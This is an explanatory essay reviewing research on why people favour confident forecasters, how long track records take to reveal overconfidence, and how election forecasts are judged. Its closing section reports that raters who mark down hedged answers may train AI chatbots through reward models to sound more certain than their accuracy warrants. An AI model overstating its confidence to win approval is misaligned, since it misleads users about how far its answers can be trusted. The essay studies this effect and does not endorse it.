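In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) report nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before, a pattern Dietvorst later found again with dice and petals. In fields where nobody can predict well, this leads people to favour riskier methods, such as human judgement, that often perform worse overall. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people accept more very bad forecasts in return for a better chance of very good ones.

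This could be a mistake, or it could reflect a different loss function, meaning a different view of how much an error of each size matters. Logic doesn't require people to square their errors, and researchers who assume that people do can find bias where there is none. Dietvorst discusses a 1978 study that treated students as self-serving because they predicted they would live ten years longer than average. In the United States in 2015, the average age at death was 78.9 but the most common was 87, so such students might be naming the most likely age at death.

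However, the preference can cost people money. In one of Dietvorst's experiments, 502 participants watched two models make nine predictions. The first model was exactly right six times but missed the other three by 3, 7 and 11. The second was never exactly right but had a lower average squared error. Participants then chose a model for a prediction that would earn them $1.21 minus one cent for each unit of squared error. The first model would earn about $1.01 on average and the second about $1.07, but 87 per cent chose the first. Some may have thought the three misses were flukes.

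Most participants were willing to give up exact hits to avoid large errors. In another experiment, 92 per cent preferred a model that was always off by one to a model that was exactly right twice in ten predictions and off by 4 or 8 the rest of the time.

A further experiment let 501 people rely on either a model or their own predictions. The model was always off by one for some participants, while for the others it was exactly right half the time and off by two the other half. Both versions earned 90 cents on average, and only 11 participants had outperformed the model in 20 practice rounds. Yet 36 per cent of the first group chose the model, compared with 51 per cent of the second. Those who relied on themselves usually earned less than they would have with the model.

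Whether this preference is a mistake depends on its cause, and Dietvorst suggests several. People may remember predictions only as right, nearly right or wrong, and so lose information they would want to use. They may also have learned from competitions that only the best answer earns a prize, in which case they may value being exactly right. Dietvorst thinks people might care more about large errors when choosing a method for many predictions at once, which would suggest they do not hold this preference firmly.

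Even a client who wants to be right as often as possible doesn't need a forecaster to round probabilities to certainties. If the forecaster gives a stock a 70 per cent chance of rising, the client can bet that it will. But if the forecaster says the stock will certainly rise, the client can't tell whether the forecaster believed the chance was 70 per cent or 99.

### Mistakes that no preference excuses

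Depending on their goals, people can reasonably like decisive forecasts, narrow ranges and forecasters who picked the right side. But Price and Stone's students got a fact wrong when they overestimated how many of the overconfident adviser's calls were correct, and no goal justifies that. A client who makes the same error will choose badly by their own standard, whether they want profit, precision or to be right.

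The effects of wording and layout are nearly as hard to defend. Yeung's two wordings of the football forecast would lead to the same bet, and rearranging a forecaster's record does not change how useful the forecasts are to a given user.

A client who thinks confident people usually know more could reasonably start out leaning towards the bolder stock adviser. But after ten stocks, the evidence favours the other adviser by 25 to 1. To still be undecided between the two, the client would have to have started out about 96 per cent sure that the bolder adviser's probabilities were the right ones.

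## Whether people dislike uncertainty or only hesitant speakers

Many advisers assume that clients want a definite answer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want". Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) calls this view conventional wisdom. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that MBA students often ask their professors not to use probabilities or say "it depends". An economist who prepares population projections for local councils writes in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) that planners usually want a single number for each year.

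These complaints could be about the forecast or the forecaster. Someone who says "there is a 57 per cent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" is uncertain about the game but may be sure of the number. Someone who says "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" names a winner but sounds hesitant. If people dislike uncertainty itself, they should prefer "the Cubs will win" to both statements. If they dislike only hesitant speakers, they should rate only the second statement lower.

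### Separating the speaker from the forecast

Gaertig and Simmons tested this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. A different person gave them advice about each game. The advice was always good, because Gaertig and Simmons based it on well-calibrated betting markets.

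Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but" and others did not. Separately, the advice itself was either certain or uncertain. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

Advisers who said they were not sure got much lower ratings. Uncertain advice usually did not:

| Form of the advice | Rating compared with certain advice |
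|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that…" | About the same |
| "The Chicago Cubs are more likely to win" | No lower |
| A range, such as "between 197 and 217 points" | No lower |
| "The Chicago Cubs will probably win the game" | Lower |

Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice when they made their own predictions.

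In the last two studies, people chose between an adviser who gave a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate chance. The adviser who gave the chance was chosen by 82.4 per cent of people when that adviser came second, and by 83.8 per cent when that adviser came first.

Marking down someone who says "I am not sure" is reasonable, because people who say that often know less. Participants could not have known that the hesitant advisers' tips were as good as everyone else's.

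The result for "probably" is harder to explain, because "more likely" is also vague and people did not mind it. People may hear "more likely" as a comparison of the two teams, and "probably" as a mild form of "I am not sure".

In a laboratory study, people's preference for uncertain advice over certain advice was stronger when the stated chance was higher. INSEAD Knowledge reports that participants liked chances such as 73 or 85 per cent better than those close to 50, which Gaertig and Simmons attributed to higher numbers being more informative. The economist who wrote about the studies found this puzzling, because if people like higher chances better, they should like a prediction that sounds 100 per cent certain best of all. The economist suggests that people don't find complete certainty credible.

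That is especially plausible in sport, where fans have seen favourites lose. Gaertig and Simmons warn against applying their results to every situation. For example, a manager who has already chosen a job candidate may prefer to hear that the person is "definitely" rather than "probably" the best.

### Adding a range to a best guess

People might rate uncertain advice highly but still not act on it, so Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…* (2023), tested whether people would stake money on it. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made their own predictions, mostly about upcoming games, and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. In one study, some participants read only that the model's best prediction for an American football game was 45 total points. Others also read that there was a 75 per cent chance of a total between 30 and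 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether their own prediction or the advice would determine their bonus.

Adding a range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice. The effect was positive in nine of the ten studies about sport and statistically significant in five.

In the tenth study, participants could adjust their own predictions instead of choosing between the two. Gaertig and Simmons measured how far they moved towards the advice:

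weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (advice − first prediction).

Someone who first predicts 35 points, sees advice of 45 and settles on 40 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Adding a range to the advice raised the average weight by 0.03 to 0.04. With that increase, a person whose first prediction was ten points away from the advice would move another 0.3 to 0.4 points toward it.

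These effects are small, but they are evidence against the idea that advisers lose influence by admitting uncertainty. They are weaker evidence that people like uncertainty, because the studies compared stated uncertainty with best guesses that gave no range, not with claims of certainty. Gaertig and Simmons also suggest that some people used the range to check their own predictions. A participant who had predicted 70 points would learn from the range of 30 to 60 that this was probably too high. That participant would be responding to the confident claim that values outside the range were unlikely, not to the adviser's modesty.

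The effect did not depend on whether the advice was any good, so a range can also make poor advice a little more persuasive.

### Who gains from sounding less sure

In 2010, the consumer researchers Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala reported that expressing uncertainty made experts more persuasive but made people without expertise less persuasive. This could partly explain why confidence seems to help some advisers and not others. But the replication atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists only one attempt to repeat the work, by Løhre and colleagues in 2024, and records that attempt as a failure.

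The replication used a restaurant recommendation and had 1,018 participants. Sounding certain made an expert's recommendation more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations, a small effect and the opposite of the expected one. For a non-expert, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. The reason a speaker gave for being certain or uncertain made no clear difference. These results fit the finding that saying "I am not sure" harms advisers, and suggest that expertise does not protect them.

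Listeners' habits of thought may matter more than speakers' expertise. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath measured reflective thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who did well on the test tended to distrust high confidence, while those who did worse took it as a sign of expertise. This difference appeared with financial advice, product performance and sport, whether people judged one forecaster or chose between several.

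If some participants prefer confident forecasts and others prefer less confident ones, their preferences can cancel out in the average. A study might then find no overall preference even though most participants had one.

### "Unlikely" and "20 per cent"

Forecasters can express uncertainty in words or numbers. Jenkins, Harris and Lark's *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2018) starts from the finding that people often take "unlikely" to mean a chance of about 20 per cent, so events described that way should still happen about one time in five. It examines how much credibility a forecaster loses when one does.

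Their earlier paper, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), compared words, numbers and a mixture of both. Before people knew the outcome, the format did not affect how credible or correct the forecaster seemed, or whether people would evacuate. After an "unlikely" event happened, forecasters who used only the word lost more credibility than those who gave a number. A range of 10 to 30 per cent protected forecasters' credibility as much as a single figure did, so the advantage of numbers does not seem to come from their precision.

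People may simply prefer numbers, or words and numbers may direct attention to different outcomes. According to a conference poster by Jenkins (2018), "unlikely" focuses attention on the event not happening, while numbers tend to make people think of it happening. A forecaster who said "a 20 per cent chance of a flood" at least mentioned a flood, just as the student in Yeung's experiments who gave the winning team a 30 per cent chance mentioned that it could win. Jenkins and Harris (2020) considered this explanation in a later paper.

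The original experiments could not settle the question because every forecast in them had favoured the outcome that did not happen. Two later experiments, with 859 participants in total, also included forecasts that favoured the outcome that did. A financial adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had about a 20 per cent chance of doing so (25 per cent in the second experiment). When the stock rose, the adviser who had given a number seemed more credible, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When it fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" seemed more credible, by 0.80 and 0.46. When the forecast was that the stock was "likely" to rise, or had a 70 or 75 per cent chance, using a word or a number made no measurable difference. If people simply preferred numbers, the adviser who gave one should have seemed more credible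 in every case.

A calibrated adviser could even gain from using the word. Suppose that the stocks rise a quarter of the time, as forecast, and that clients judge each forecast separately. The figures from the second experiment then give "unlikely" an average advantage of about

0.75 × 0.46 − 0.25 × 0.80 ≈ 0.15

standard deviations. The number protects the adviser's reputation on the occasions when the unlikely event happens, but the word does more for it the rest of the time. The number would come out ahead only if more than about 37 per cent of the stocks rose.

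The client learns less from the word, though. Participants in the second experiment took "unlikely" to mean 48 per cent on average, and "likely" to mean 63 per cent. They thought numbers expressed the probability more clearly but words gave a clearer recommendation. Advisers seemed most credible when they appeared to have made a clear recommendation that turned out well. Once this was taken into account, the distance between the forecast and the outcome had almost no further connection with credibility. This supports the view that people mostly judge a forecast by whether it came true, except that they judge the advice they think the forecaster was giving.

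### "It is certain" and "I am certain"

Speakers can also sound less confident when they say they are certain. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, ran nine studies with 2,784 participants to compare plain statements with statements that included the word "certain". In the first study, one man in a pub says that a nearby city is 50 miles away, and another says he is certain that a different city is 50 miles away. Of the participants who compared them, 58 per cent thought the man who made the plain statement was more confident.

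People usually say "I am certain it is raining" only when someone has doubted it. Mentioning certainty can therefore suggest that the claim is disputed, or that the speaker is relying on judgement rather than measurement. Across the studies, people often trusted plain statements more than statements that claimed certainty. They also thought "it is certain" was more accurate than "I am certain", perhaps because the impersonal wording sounds like a report of the facts.

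Adding "certain" can also change the meaning of an estimate. Most participants took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600. A speaker who adds "certain" to sound more exact may seem to be giving a minimum.

The difference between personal and impersonal wording also appears in the 2018 sports studies. Participants rated "There is a 57% chance" higher than a flat prediction, but rated "I am X% confident" about the same as one. Both phrases can express the same probability, but the first seems to describe the game and the second the speaker's state of mind.

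However, those studies also found that advisers who began with "I am very confident that" got higher ratings than those who did not. The subject may explain the difference. Saying you are certain of a road's length invites suspicion because anyone can look it up, whereas a statement of confidence about tonight's game may tell listeners something they can't look up. The speaker's expertise may matter too. Teigen and Juanchich cite earlier work in which people found experts more convincing when they spoke personally, and non-experts more convincing when they spoke impersonally.

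These findings also suggest an answer to the economist's puzzle. If people do not hear "the Cubs will win" as a claim of 100 per cent certainty, they need not prefer it to a forecast of 85 per cent. The statement may sound like a fan's opinion, while the percentage may sound like the result of analysis.

### Why overconfident advisers can still win

People may not mind uncertain advice, even though Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident financial adviser. Both advisers gave a percentage for every stock, so neither sounded hesitant. The 2018 studies mainly compared a percentage with a flat prediction. People can prefer "57 per cent" to "will win" and also prefer 95 per cent to 70, and their liking for chances well above 50 per cent suggests that many do.

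The studies also differed in how many forecasts people saw from each adviser. Price and Stone's students saw each adviser's estimates for a series of stocks, so they could see that one adviser separated likely winners from likely losers more sharply. In the sports studies, each piece of advice came from a different person. Someone who reads a single forecast of 57 per cent cannot tell whether that adviser gives every game about the same chance or uses such numbers only for close games.

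Another difference is that the students in Price and Stone's study compared two advisers, while most participants in the sports studies rated one at a time. Comparing advisers makes any difference in confidence easier to notice. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most people chose the uncertain adviser in the 2018 studies that included a choice, and Palmeira and Heath found the same pattern in ratings and choices.

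Competition may still matter by changing how advisers behave. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes an experiment by Don Moore in which volunteers earned money for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. More confident advisers found more buyers, and the advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. This trend disappeared when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice. Before paying, buyers could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen, so they had little else to judge by. Participants in the sports studies could read the advice itself.

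Guessing a weight also differs from predicting a game, because the person in the photograph already has a weight that a better-informed adviser could know. In a talk, Rude (2023) asked whether the type of uncertainty could reconcile the two sets of findings. Psychologists distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. A client may take a wide range as a sign of ignorance when the answer is knowable, but as good sense when it depends on chance. Palmeira and Heath's results fit this idea, since reflective thinkers stopped distrusting high confidence when the situation suggested that certainty was possible. But in five other experiments, people paid little attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the type of uncertainty.

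### An experiment to separate the explanations

No experiment described here varied all these features together. A new experiment could use the two advisers with ten stocks, who favour the same outcomes, but one gives each a 70 per cent chance and the other 95 per cent. A third adviser would say only that each stock "will rise" or "will fall". For half of the participants, each adviser would begin with "I am not sure, but". Some participants would see one forecast from each adviser and others would see all ten, before any results were known. Half would rate a single adviser, and half would choose one to follow with real money.

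The explanations predict different results when nobody sounds hesitant:

| If people… | 95% against 70%, one stock | 95% against 70%, ten stocks | "Will rise" against 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike uncertainty itself | Prefer 95% | Prefer 95%, about as strongly | Prefer "will rise" |
| Dislike only hesitant speakers | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Take sharp differences between stocks as a sign of skill | Weak preference for 95% | Stronger preference for 95% | Prefer 70%, unless "will rise" sounds like 100% |

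Saying "I am not sure, but" could lower an adviser's ratings under all three explanations, so that result alone could not decide between them. If the phrase lowered ratings more for the adviser who said 70 per cent than for the one who said 95, people would probably be treating the lower number as a kind of hesitation too.

The experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group, each making one choice, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, like the one in the 2023 studies. A few dozen would be enough to detect a preference as strong as the one for approximate chances over flat predictions. Repeating the experiment with facts that the advisers could have looked up, such as last year's share prices, would show whether people are less forgiving of uncertainty when the answer is knowable.

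## Whether a visible track record corrects the impression

People who hear a single forecast can judge the forecaster only by manner, wording and reasons. After a few dozen forecasts, they can also use the forecaster's record. If they trusted confidence only because they had nothing better to go on, the record should change their minds, but it will help less if they only count how often the forecaster was right.

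### Confident witnesses who make mistakes

The psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues think that listeners presume a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's knowledge until they see evidence that it does not. If this *calibration hypothesis* is right, a speaker who was sure and wrong should lose more credibility than one who was unsure and wrong.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which witnesses lost more credibility for an error if they had been confident about it. In one, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found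 the hesitant witness more credible, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society.

The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it showed how far each witness's confidence could be trusted. A witness who was confidently wrong about the morning may also be confidently wrong about the crash.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom they believed depended on whether the witness had good grounds for being confident, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

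"Calibration" has a looser meaning in this research than in forecast scoring. Tenney and colleagues call a witness well calibrated if the witness is confident when right and unsure when wrong. This meaning is closer to resolution, because it concerns how well people separate what they know from what they don't.

### Guessing weights from photographs

Sah and colleagues tested the calibration hypothesis against the confidence heuristic. In their first experiment, 184 people guessed the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants spread their confidence over 14 ten-pound bands, saw which band an adviser favoured and how confident the adviser was, and could then revise their guess. The experimenters told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture, and gave them lottery tickets for accuracy, as measured by a version of the Brier score.

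Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. Two were highly confident, at 95 per cent on average, and two were unsure, at 30 per cent. In each pair, one adviser named the correct band for all of the first five photographs, and the other missed by two to four bands every time. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They then rated how competent, reliable and trustworthy the adviser seemed, among other things. Another experiment repeated this with 120 people:

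| Adviser | Credibility in the first experiment | Credibility in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Both times, advisers who were wrong got lower ratings if they had been confident. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people judge forecasts only by whether they were right, since the confident and less confident advisers had both been wrong five times out of five.

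However, participants did not rate advisers higher simply for being well calibrated. They rated the unsure adviser who was always right far above the unsure adviser who was always wrong, even though the first was badly underconfident. In the repeat, the difference between the two accurate advisers' ratings was small enough to be due to chance, so underconfidence lowered ratings little, if at all.

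In addition, participants penalised confident error only in what they said about the adviser. In Sah and colleagues' first experiment, participants moved their guesses 84% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was accurate and 54% when the adviser was inaccurate. The adviser's confidence made no clear difference to how far they moved.

### When checking has a price

The repeat was part of a larger experiment with 377 people, which also tested what happens when a record is missing or has to be bought. Some participants never learned whether their adviser was right. Others could buy this information for one lottery ticket before each of five photographs, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

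When participants got no feedback on whether advisers were right, they rated confident advisers higher than unsure ones (3.54 against 3.20) and moved further towards their advice (0.93 of the way against 0.60). The 3.54 rating was well below the 4.41 they gave confident advisers they had seen to be right, so they only partly assumed that untested confident advisers were accurate. But they followed both groups' advice about equally closely.

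When feedback was for sale, participants bought it only 22 per cent of the time. Those with an unsure adviser bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five, and those with a confident adviser 0.63 times. People who never bought it moved 83 per cent of the way towards confident advice and 42 per cent of the way towards unsure advice. Among those who did buy it, the adviser's confidence made no difference, although these people may already have been more careful.

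Refusing to pay may have been reasonable, because the price was high. Someone who presumes that advisers are calibrated also sees less need to check a claim made with 95 per cent confidence than one made with 30 per cent. Such a person is therefore least likely to check overconfident advisers, who have the most to lose from a check.

### Buyers and followers

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice, and overconfidence helped them sell it. Advisers were overconfident even when each was paired with one customer. Competing for buyers made them more overconfident, even when some advisers were better than others.

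Crossing Wall Street describes a weight-guessing market in which buyers, in the later rounds, tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong. But their attraction to confidence outweighed this tendency.

The management researcher Alex Van Zant reported in 2021 that advisers overstated their confidence even when the people they advised punished them for it. A visible track record could therefore correct a client's opinion of an adviser without making the adviser more honest.

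Sports predictions on Twitter offer a test outside the laboratory, because everyone can soon see who was right. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, collected 1.6 million predictions around the 2012 baseball playoffs. They counted a prediction as confident if it said one team would "destroy" another, but not if it said "beat". Among professional pundits, calling every game correctly was associated with about 3.5 per cent more followers, and always being confident with almost 17 per cent more. For amateurs, the figures were 7 and almost 20 per cent. Smith and Wooten conclude that audiences themselves want confidence, since amateurs have no television network to please.

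The comparison probably understates how much accuracy matters, because Smith and Wooten measured accuracy over a few weeks, while pundits had built their followings over years. The sports network ESPN's account made only 27 predictions and got 41 per cent right. With so few predictions, an account that is right half the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, and this noise hides part of any link between skill and popularity. "Destroy" may also attract readers because it is more fun to read than "beat".

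People can also be slow to learn from a record when confidence plays no part. In *The Expert and the Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues asked British participants 11 questions about economic policy and offered them two computerised advisers. For each question, one adviser had an 85 per cent chance of giving the answer that academic economists agreed on, and otherwise answered at random. The other always gave the most popular answer among laypeople, which was right for six of the 11 questions. Participants could earn money by choosing the more accurate adviser, but most chose the one that gave popular answers.

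They then went through the questions again, learning the correct answer each time and switching advisers if they wished. Their choices improved "only slowly and partially". A question that only one adviser gets right should shift the odds towards that adviser by a factor of

(0.85 × 0.45) / (0.55 × 0.15) ≈ 4.6,

so two such questions should shift them by a factor of 21. To use this evidence fully, participants had to remember what the other adviser had said. But many also seem to have trusted the adviser who agreed with them, and to have held on to that trust after seeing that adviser's mistakes.

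### How long a record has to be

The participants who judged weights saw a record so extreme that anyone could notice a problem without statistics. An adviser whose 95 per cent confidence was justified would be wrong five times in a row only about once in three million attempts.

Price and Stone's overconfident adviser was much harder to detect. According to Sah and colleagues, both advisers in that study were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and the overconfident one gave the favoured outcome a probability about 15 percentage points higher, such as 80 per cent instead of 65. Someone going through the stocks one at a time would see the overconfident adviser give the closer forecast on most of them. Sah and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results differed from Price and Stone's. They also note that Price and Stone's students did not make their own forecasts and do not seem to have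 had money at stake.

A short record can mislead even a client who calculates Brier scores. Suppose that a calibrated adviser always gives the favoured outcome a probability of q, and a bolder adviser always gives it q + g. The calibrated adviser's average advantage is g² per forecast, but the advantage varies from one forecast to the next with a standard deviation of 2g√(q(1 − q)). If the forecasts are independent, the number needed for the calibrated adviser to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead is about

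n = (1.645 × 2g√(q(1 − q)) / g²)² ≈ 10.8 q(1 − q) / g².

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the average that cuts off the top 5 per cent of a bell curve. For advisers who are right 70 per cent of the time, the formula gives these figures:

| Calibrated adviser says | Bolder adviser says | Average advantage per forecast | Standard deviation | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
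| 70% | 95% | 0.0625 | 0.229 | 36 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.183 | 57 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.092 | 227 |
| 70% | 75% | 0.0025 | 0.046 | 909 |

Halving an adviser's exaggeration quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it. If two advisers are right three quarters of the time and their forecasts differ by 15 points, detecting the exaggeration takes about 90 forecasts. Price and Stone's advisers roughly fit this description, but the students in their study saw 24 forecasts.

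With only ten stocks, the adviser who says 70 per cent will have the better score about 85 per cent of the time. The bolder adviser scores better the rest of the time, when nine or ten calls are right. Nine right calls would favour the bolder adviser by 2.6 to 1. A client who compares scores correctly after ten stocks will therefore pick the wrong adviser about one time in seven.

Real records are usually weaker than these figures suggest, because forecasts are rarely independent. Most stocks rise in a boom, so an adviser who is right about one will tend to be right about others. If ρ is the correlation between being right on one forecast and being right on another, N forecasts made at the same time are worth only

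N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten stocks are worth 3.6 independent forecasts, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than five.

### Presidential elections

This problem is acute for election forecasters because the United States elects a president only once every four years. At that rate, it would take 144 years to tell a calibrated forecaster who says 70 per cent from one who says 95, and about 900 years to tell 70 from 80.

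Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, made similar calculations. They imagined a forecaster who always gives the likely winner an 89 per cent chance and is perfectly calibrated. The figure is the chance of winning that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight finally gave Joe Biden in 2020. They then worked out how long it would take for this forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of a better Brier score than various rivals:

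| Rival always says | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 80% | 492 |
| 85% | 2,588 |

Counting correct winners is an even slower way to judge a forecaster. FiveThirtyEight had named the winner in three of the previous four elections. A forecaster who is right that often would need 96 years to have a 95 per cent chance of calling more elections correctly than someone tossing a coin.

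Scoring presidential forecasts state by state adds less evidence than 50 independent results would, because when polls overstate a candidate's support in one state, they tend to do so in others. Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections assuming that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right, and compared it with other published forecasts. Even using every state's result, it took 84 years to show that the model was better than *The Economist*'s forecast. Good state forecasts also do not guarantee a good national one, because a few closely fought states can decide the election.

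The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on *The Economist*'s forecasts, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that data are indeed scarce, but he objected to treating each election as a simple win or loss. Forecasters also predict the margin, and it would have been ridiculous to treat a landslide such as Ronald Reagan's in 1984 as a coin toss.

The margin of victory can provide much more evidence about a forecast's quality than the winner alone. Suppose one forecaster expects a candidate to win by 10 points and another expects a tie, both with a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate wins by 9. A win is about twice as likely under the first forecast, which made it almost certain, as under the second, which made it an even chance. A 9-point margin is about 12 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. One election can therefore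 be enough to tell a good forecast from a poor one.

Serious forecasts of a close race differ much less. If the two forecasters had expected margins of 3 points and 1 point, and the candidate won by 3, the result would be only 1.13 times as likely under the better forecast. Gelman accepts that results alone will never show which of several reasonable forecasts is best. But they can expose reckless ones, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99 per cent chance in 2016. Her defeat was ten times as likely under the 90 per cent forecast that some prominent forecasters gave.

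Grimmer and colleagues replied that this does not justify the probabilities. Unless someone can check them, nobody can know whether a model's daily changes mean any more than a television pundit's musings. Testing those changes is one way to get more evidence from each election. The economist Rajiv Sethi, whom Gelman consulted, proposes giving each model a virtual trader that bets in a prediction market according to the model's changing probabilities, and using the trader's profit to measure the model's accuracy.

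### Hiring a forecaster after one election

A politician who wants to hire a forecaster for the next campaign cannot wait a century for a track record to build up. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, consider how the politician should decide whether to hire a forecaster after following them through one campaign and seeing the result. They assume that good forecasters get more accurate information than poor ones, and that all forecasters will say whatever makes them look good.

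If forecasters reported honestly, steady predictions would be a sign of skill, because more accurate information favors the same candidate more often. But once the politician rewards steadiness, a poor forecaster can look skilled by repeating the same prediction. Deb and colleagues prove that, among hiring rules that don't use randomness, the best is to ask once who will win and hire the forecaster only if the answer is right. The best time to ask is when good forecasters have their largest advantage over poor ones, which may be well before election day because poor forecasters may have caught up by the end.

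Marking a forecast right or wrong can therefore be the best policy when there is only one result to go on and the forecaster wants the job, but it is still a weak test. If half of all forecasters are good and name the winner 80 per cent of the time, while the rest do so 60 per cent of the time, then 57 per cent of those who name the winner will be good.

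## How raters and reward models treat hedged AI answers

People who rate the answers of AI chatbots seldom see how the forecasts turn out. If a user asks whether a takeover will go through this year, the rater has to judge the chatbot's forecast months before anyone knows the outcome, based only on its confidence and its explanation.

Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. When raters mark down answers that hedge with phrases such as "probably" or "I am not sure, but", the training may make chatbots sound more certain than their accuracy justifies.

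### From a rater's choice to a trained system

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a huge collection of writing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the next steps in *Position*. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices, known as preference data, to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will like. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

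One answer to the takeover question might be "Yes, the regulator will approve the deal by October." The other might be "Probably. I would put it at 70 per cent rather than higher because the regulator blocked a similar deal last year." The rater picks one, and that choice becomes part of the reward model's training data.

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The predicted chance that a rater will choose answer A over answer B is usually

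P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

The difference between a reward model's scores for two answers gives the probability that a rater will choose one over the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance. Developers train the model to minimise −log P, where P is the probability it assigned to the answer the rater chose. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the model learns to forecast raters' choices rather than whether answers are true. If raters choose hedged answers less often than equally good plain ones, even a perfectly calibrated reward model will give hedged answers lower scores.

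Raters can miss errors even when a question already has an answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared raters' overall scores with the specific faults in each answer. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the overall score, but much less than some other faults did. The paper suggests that raters' first impression of an answer affects how they judge its details.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often make up a preference on the spot, using whatever cues stand out. They expect choices between clearly good and clearly bad answers to be more reliable. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on what was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Those ratings concerned harm rather than forecasts, but a rater who cannot check a forecast also has to rely on cues, and hedges are easy to notice.

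### Hedges in early preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for signs of this in four public preference datasets that developers had used to train a reward model for OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The researchers counted how many of the chosen and rejected texts contained hedges, and how many contained expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain".

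| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

The differences are statistically significant but very small. Since each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, raters chose roughly 47 per cent of the hedged texts and 48 per cent of those that expressed certainty.

The pattern was slightly clearer when types of text were compared directly. Raters chose hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones and 8 per cent less often than those that expressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". But they chose plain texts 9 per cent more often than those that expressed certainty, which raters should have liked best if they were simply rewarding confidence. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters were biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. This fits Gaertig and Simmons's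 finding that saying "I am not sure" harms an adviser.

These figures do not show that the hedges caused the rejections. A language model may hedge more on questions it answers poorly, so raters might have rejected hedged answers for being wrong or unhelpful. One data set consisted of summaries, where a hedge can be a mistake if the original text had none. Another has "synthetic" in its name, so people may not have made all of the choices in it.

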